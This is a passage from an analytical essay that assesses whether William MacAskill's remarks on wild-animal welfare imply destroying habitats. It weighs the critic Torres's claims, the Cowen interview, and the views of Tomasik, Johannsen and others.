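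The person who shared the review said it also made an interesting point about animals, but nobody discussed that point. No one seems to have published a reply to Torres about the wild-animal sentence itself, either. Judging whether Torres misrepresents that sentence therefore requires comparing Torres's account with the book, and Torres's answers to Balwit are a fair standard to apply.

By that standard, MacAskill's uncertainty matters, because if he were sure that wild fish have bad lives, the weight he gives them could easily make the present world bad on balance. The line "he judges their lives to be worse than nothing" therefore misstates his position, while the ellipsis in the quotation only makes it sound a little firmer.

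Torres's point about theories with terrible implications is a better defence, and it doesn't depend on leaving out any of the passage. MacAskill does assert that if wild lives are bad on average, human growth has been good for wild animals. Torres can say that any theory with this implication is a bad one. But the comparison with killing babies involves a theory about what people ought to do, while MacAskill's sentence is about how things have gone for wild animals. The fact that Torres is criticising a view and not a person doesn't help here either, because on the podcast they were telling listeners what MacAskill writes in a particular book, and "net positive" turns a claim about wild animals into a claim about everyone.

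## Whether the passage supports destroying habitats

MacAskill claims that if wild animals' lives are bad on average, it is better for wild animals that there are fewer of them. Apart from the gaps already noted, such as the polluted lake, the conclusion follows from the condition. But this is only a claim about which state of affairs is better. MacAskill doesn't claim in the passage that people should clear forests so that fewer animals exist.

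People often accept that fewer lives of some kind would be better without accepting that anyone should reduce their number. Suppose war and disease have made most lives in some region worse than nothing. On the total view, fewer such lives would be better, but hardly anyone would conclude that the government should shrink the region's population. The obvious response is to end the war and treat the disease. One Effective Altruism Forum user makes much the same comparison when arguing against shrinking wild populations.

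To get from MacAskill's sentence to clearing a forest, someone would need at least four more things:

1. Enough confidence that the animals in that forest have bad lives, since an average over all wild animals is a poor guide to any one place.
2. No better option, such as treating the animals' diseases or spending the money on something else.
3. Acceptable side effects, both for people and for the animals that remain.
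4. No duty or competing value that rules it out, such as a duty not to kill.

By calling the premise plausible, MacAskill gives a little support to the first. He doesn't discuss the other three in the passage.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan similarly distinguishes principle from practice in *The Meat Eaters* (2010), an essay on the National Humanities Center's website. He asks whether people ought to end predation if they could do so with little sacrifice. But he concedes that it would be unwise to try now, because nobody can foresee the effects. Without predators, for example, plant-eaters might multiply until they ran out of food.

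### What MacAskill told Tyler Cowen

The economist Tyler Cowen put the action claim to MacAskill directly in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler. They recorded it on 7 July 2022, about six weeks before the book came out, so MacAskill wasn't backing down in response to the book's critics.

Cowen first asked how to judge an animal's wellbeing. He said wild animals may live in terror, but they seem to want to stay alive. MacAskill finds the arguments for hedonism, the view that only conscious experiences make a life go well or badly, very strong. He thinks it is "very nonobvious" whether wild animals have good lives on that view. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, he thinks the world looks a lot better, because living things generally want to go on living. So the premise that wild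 animals have bad lives depends on an unsettled question in ethics as well as on biology.

Cowen then suggested that, on MacAskill's view, people should possibly spend much of their time and resources "going around destroying nature". MacAskill called this "a possible implication" but very unlikely to be the best thing people could do. Cowen pointed out that there is a lot of nature and that people have very effective bombs. MacAskill answered that "there's far more future". He said that anyone willing to follow philosophical reasoning as far as removing nature should take our effect on the long-run future much more seriously. He added that he didn't know whether wild animals' lives were good or bad, and that the answer depends heavily on whether ants are conscious.

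This concedes something to Torres, since MacAskill could have said that his views never imply such a thing. His reply about the future is also weaker than it sounds. If safeguarding the future does more good than clearing forests, it should come first, but clearing forests could still be worth doing as a lower priority.

Cowen made this kind of objection himself later in the interview, about abortion. MacAskill had said that banning it was very unlikely to be the best way to get larger families. Cowen replied that it might be the 37th-best way and still do more good than harm. MacAskill answered that one has to take different moral perspectives into account. He thinks it is good for people to give to charity, but said this is "a far cry" from locking up those who don't. He didn't apply this distinction between a value claim and an action claim to wild animals, but it would have been a better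 answer to the question about destroying nature than the one he gave.

Later in the conversation, MacAskill argued that concern for wild animals isn't far from common sense. People care about their pets' wellbeing, and he doesn't think an animal matters less because it lives in the wild, so he thinks it may be good to spend money on improving wild animals' lives. But he also thinks that worries about interference backfiring are "just good" arguments, since stopping predators, for example, could lead to something worse. He favours more research, and would be "pretty wary of just paving over the jungle" based on a shaky judgement that the animals in it have bad lives.

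MacAskill's "wary" is fairly mild, and the reason he gives for it is that we know too little. If researchers someday firmly established the judgement, he would need a different reason to leave the jungle alone.

### A world without a biosphere

Torres's worry about the biosphere is easier to defend as a criticism of the total view than as a report of what MacAskill wrote. On that view, a forest matters only for the wellbeing of the animals in it and its effects on wellbeing elsewhere. Suppose the animals' lives add up to −100, and the forest gives people +60 through clean water, timber and walks. Clearing it would then improve the total by 40. If the forest gave people +150, they should keep it. But as technology replaces what forests do for people, that benefit could fall towards zero, and with it the case for keeping any ecosystem whose animals have bad lives. If every ecosystem were like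 this, the total view would support eliminating the biosphere.

On Population Balance, Torres imagines that people might by then have become digital beings, perhaps with simulated animals. This suggests a version of the argument that doesn't require wild animals to be miserable. If a thriving biosphere is worth +1,000, and computers using the same land and energy could run happy minds worth +1,000,000, then replacing the biosphere with the computers is better on the total view.

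Torres's version overstates the case for getting rid of the biosphere. As with the lake, making the animals happy would be better than removing them. Getting rid of the biosphere would be best only if people couldn't make the animals' lives good enough, or could replace them with something even better.

The argument also needs a rule about how to act, such as "always bring about the best outcome you can", because the total view only ranks outcomes. Utilitarians accept such a rule, but someone can hold the total view without accepting it.

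### Reasons to wait and reasons to refuse

Some of the usual objections to clearing ecosystems would disappear if people knew more or had better technology. Uncertainty is one of them, and it isn't a sufficient reason on its own to keep a forest now. Suppose that if people leave a forest alone for 1,000 years, there is a 60% chance that its animals' total wellbeing will be −1,000 and a 40% chance that it will be +1,000. The expected total is −200, which is worse than the zero that would result from clearing the forest today.

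The result changes if clearing the forest is irreversible. Suppose people instead spend the first century studying whether the animals' lives are good. That century has an expected value of −20. People then clear the forest if the lives are bad, or keep it if they are good and gain 900 over the remaining nine centuries. A 40% chance of 900 is worth 360, so waiting has an expected value of +340. But if people could easily restore a cleared forest, they could clear it now, study a similar one, and restore the first if the animals' lives turned out to be good. This would be worth +360, slightly more than waiting. The case for waiting therefore depends on how hard it is to restore the forest.

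This seems a strong practical argument, and it fits MacAskill's views better than it fits some others. He told 80,000 Hours that if it is bad to create a life full of suffering, people should think "symmetrically" that it is good to create a very happy one. The 360 comes entirely from happy lives that might never exist. Many people instead accept the Asymmetry, on which creating bad lives is bad but failing to create good ones isn't. On that view the 360 doesn't count, waiting only risks another century of bad lives, and clearing the forest now is the better choice. So MacAskill's belief in the value of extra happy lives, which Read and Torres attack, gives him a reason to leave the forest standing.

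Still, the argument only postpones the conclusion, because in the example people clear the forest as soon as they learn that the animals' lives are bad. Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, makes a similar complaint about longtermism in general. He argues that longtermists currently favour fairly ordinary policies largely because they can't predict very long-term effects well, and that their view is radical because of the policies they would favour if they could.

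Human dependence on nature works the same way. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, Read and Torres stress that people rely on the natural world to survive and have already pushed systems they don't understand into unstable states. For now, this is an overwhelming reason not to destroy the biosphere, whatever one thinks about the welfare of fish. But it would not apply to digital minds that could survive without a biosphere.

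A principled answer has to hold even when clearing the forest would produce more total wellbeing. The philosopher Kyle Johannsen gives one in *Précis of Wild Animal Ethics*, although he accepts that the typical wild animal has a terrible life. He says that people should never destroy habitat intentionally. Most of the parents in a forest have good lives, even if most of their young don't, and he thinks it is wrong to kill the parents on purpose to prevent bad lives in the future. More knowledge or better technology wouldn't change his view.

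But Johannsen's answer rules out bulldozing habitats more clearly than it rules out contraceptives, which would reduce the number of young without killing any animals. He also thinks there is reason to be less cautious about intervening if accidental damage to ecosystems might turn out well, particularly by lowering the numbers of animals that have many young.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka have another principled answer, which Sandler and Palmer summarise. They regard wild animals as members of independent, sovereign communities, so people have no right to reorganise those communities for the animals' own good. This objection would apply to contraceptives too. Someone who values wild places for their own sake has a weaker objection if that value is weighed against others, because enough suffering could outweigh it. To protect the forest at any level of suffering, they would have to say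 that some values can't be traded off.

MacAskill could give an answer of this sort. He told Cowen that he isn't a utilitarian, though utilitarianism is the view he is most inclined to argue for in seminar rooms. He thinks people should give some credence to several moral views and compromise between them. According to Bramble, MacAskill tweeted on 16 August 2022, the book's publication date, that he rejects the idea that "the ends always justify the means" and accepts moral side-constraints, which are limits on what people may do even for a good result. But his example was "don't violate people's rights!", and it is not clear that he would extend such limits to a deer. His answer to Cowen about destroying nature was mostly practical.

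### Who does want fewer wild animals

Tomasik (2016) defends the position Torres describes, writing in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering* that the loss of wildlife habitat "should in general be encouraged rather than opposed". He grants that burning a rainforest causes severe suffering at the time, but expects the suffering prevented by decades of smaller populations to outweigh it. He doubts that people could ever manage the lives of countless small fish and insects without "god-like technology", and he thinks a civilisation with that technology would care more about digital minds. So he doesn't see much point in preserving nature now to improve it later.

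Tomasik's position has some large exceptions. He focuses on plant growth because it determines how many animals an area can feed. Irrigating a desert for cattle destroys a habitat but may increase the number of animals, so he thinks preserving the desert probably reduces suffering. Fishing may increase the numbers of whatever the fish were eating. Elsewhere he warns that destroying habitats often works against global peace and stability, which he also cares about.

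His evidence is weaker than his tone suggests. He last substantially revised the essay in 2017, two years before Ng and Groff corrected the 1995 model that he quotes in support of net suffering. He also relies on WWF's index, which isn't a count of animals. Even when Ng thought suffering predominated in nature, he opposed destroying nature. He believed people would eventually be able to help the animals, and he advised "extreme caution" before disturbing the biosphere.

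A more recent example is the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), who writes in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* that he generally favours policies that reduce animal populations in the long term. He responds to the problem of the polluted lake by arguing that animals already multiply until food runs out, so a damaged environment needn't make the average life much worse. An insect that starves because of climate change might otherwise have starved a few weeks later. The argument is plausible for starvation, but less so for pollution that injures animals without killing them.

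Bentham's Bulldog treats irreversibility as an advantage, because if most lives are bad, a slow recovery is good. He cites research finding that after the extinction that wiped out the dinosaurs, plankton communities were unstable for almost two million years and the number of species took ten million years to recover. But he admits that the long-run effect of losing biodiversity is unclear, since the survivors of mass extinctions tend to be small animals with many young. Some of his evidence is very thin. He asks ChatGPT to rank environments by their number of insects and similar animals, and says he doesn't know how much to trust the answer. He is more confident that a surviving human civilisation would keep wild populations down, provided it didn't spread wildlife to other planets.

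Others who worry about wild animals reject this approach. A forum reply to Tomasik, *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, argues that nobody can show whether wild lives are good or bad overall, partly because nobody knows how many unhappy ants would outweigh a happy lion. Its author thinks some targeted interventions may help but destroying habitats is "unlikely to be justified".

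Johannsen would rather change the animals. He proposes research into gene drives, which make an edited gene so likely to pass to offspring that nearly all of an animal's descendants end up with it. Scientists would need to release relatively few edited animals. Ideally, the edits would lead parents to have fewer young and care for them better, and stop animals from preying on one another. If that proves unsafe or impossible, his second choice is a genetic painkiller that makes pain bother young animals less during their first few weeks, when they are most likely to die. He thinks advocates probably shouldn't campaign for gene editing yet, and suggests starting with vaccines and parasite control.

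If gene editing worked, clearing habitats would often fail the second of the four conditions, even for a strict utilitarian, because gene editing would be a better option. Gene editing probably wouldn't satisfy Read and Torres, who accuse MacAskill of wanting the "total domestication" of nature, because a forest whose wolves had been edited to eat plants would keep its trees but would hardly be wild.

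In a forum comment, someone who appears to be Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can with MacAskill, writes that he is "not sold" on Tomasik's starting premise that wild animal suffering gives the biosphere negative value overall, such that destroying ecosystems would be good. The attribution is probably right, because someone replying thanks "Prof. Ord" and the commenter discusses passages from his own work. He says he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who can deliberately steer the future towards what is good. He wants people to think for a very long time before deciding what to do with that power.

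MacAskill seems closer to Ord than to Tomasik, but in 2015, after the killing of Cecil the lion, he co-wrote a Quartz article arguing that a predator's death might be a good thing. Its headline called killing all predators "the most ethical choice". *I am horrified at what goes on in philosophy departments, personally* (2015), a furious blog post, objected that predation maintains biodiversity and that bears supply trees with phosphorus by killing salmon, and added that the only rational response was to kill all the philosophers.

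MacAskill later said that publishing the article had been a mistake and that he hadn't chosen the headline, but he did not retract the argument. He still considered wild animal suffering an important moral issue, but thought it was too hard to make progress on, and too strange to most people, for effective altruists to push. However, killing lions is different from clearing the savannah, and may well leave more antelope alive.

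MacAskill seems to have said little in public about destroying habitats since the Cowen interview. In his August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned preserving species, along with preserving information and backing up the internet, as something he expects to have "a very mild benefit just forever". This is weak support for wildlife, but it would be odd for someone who wanted to eliminate wildlife to recommend preserving species.
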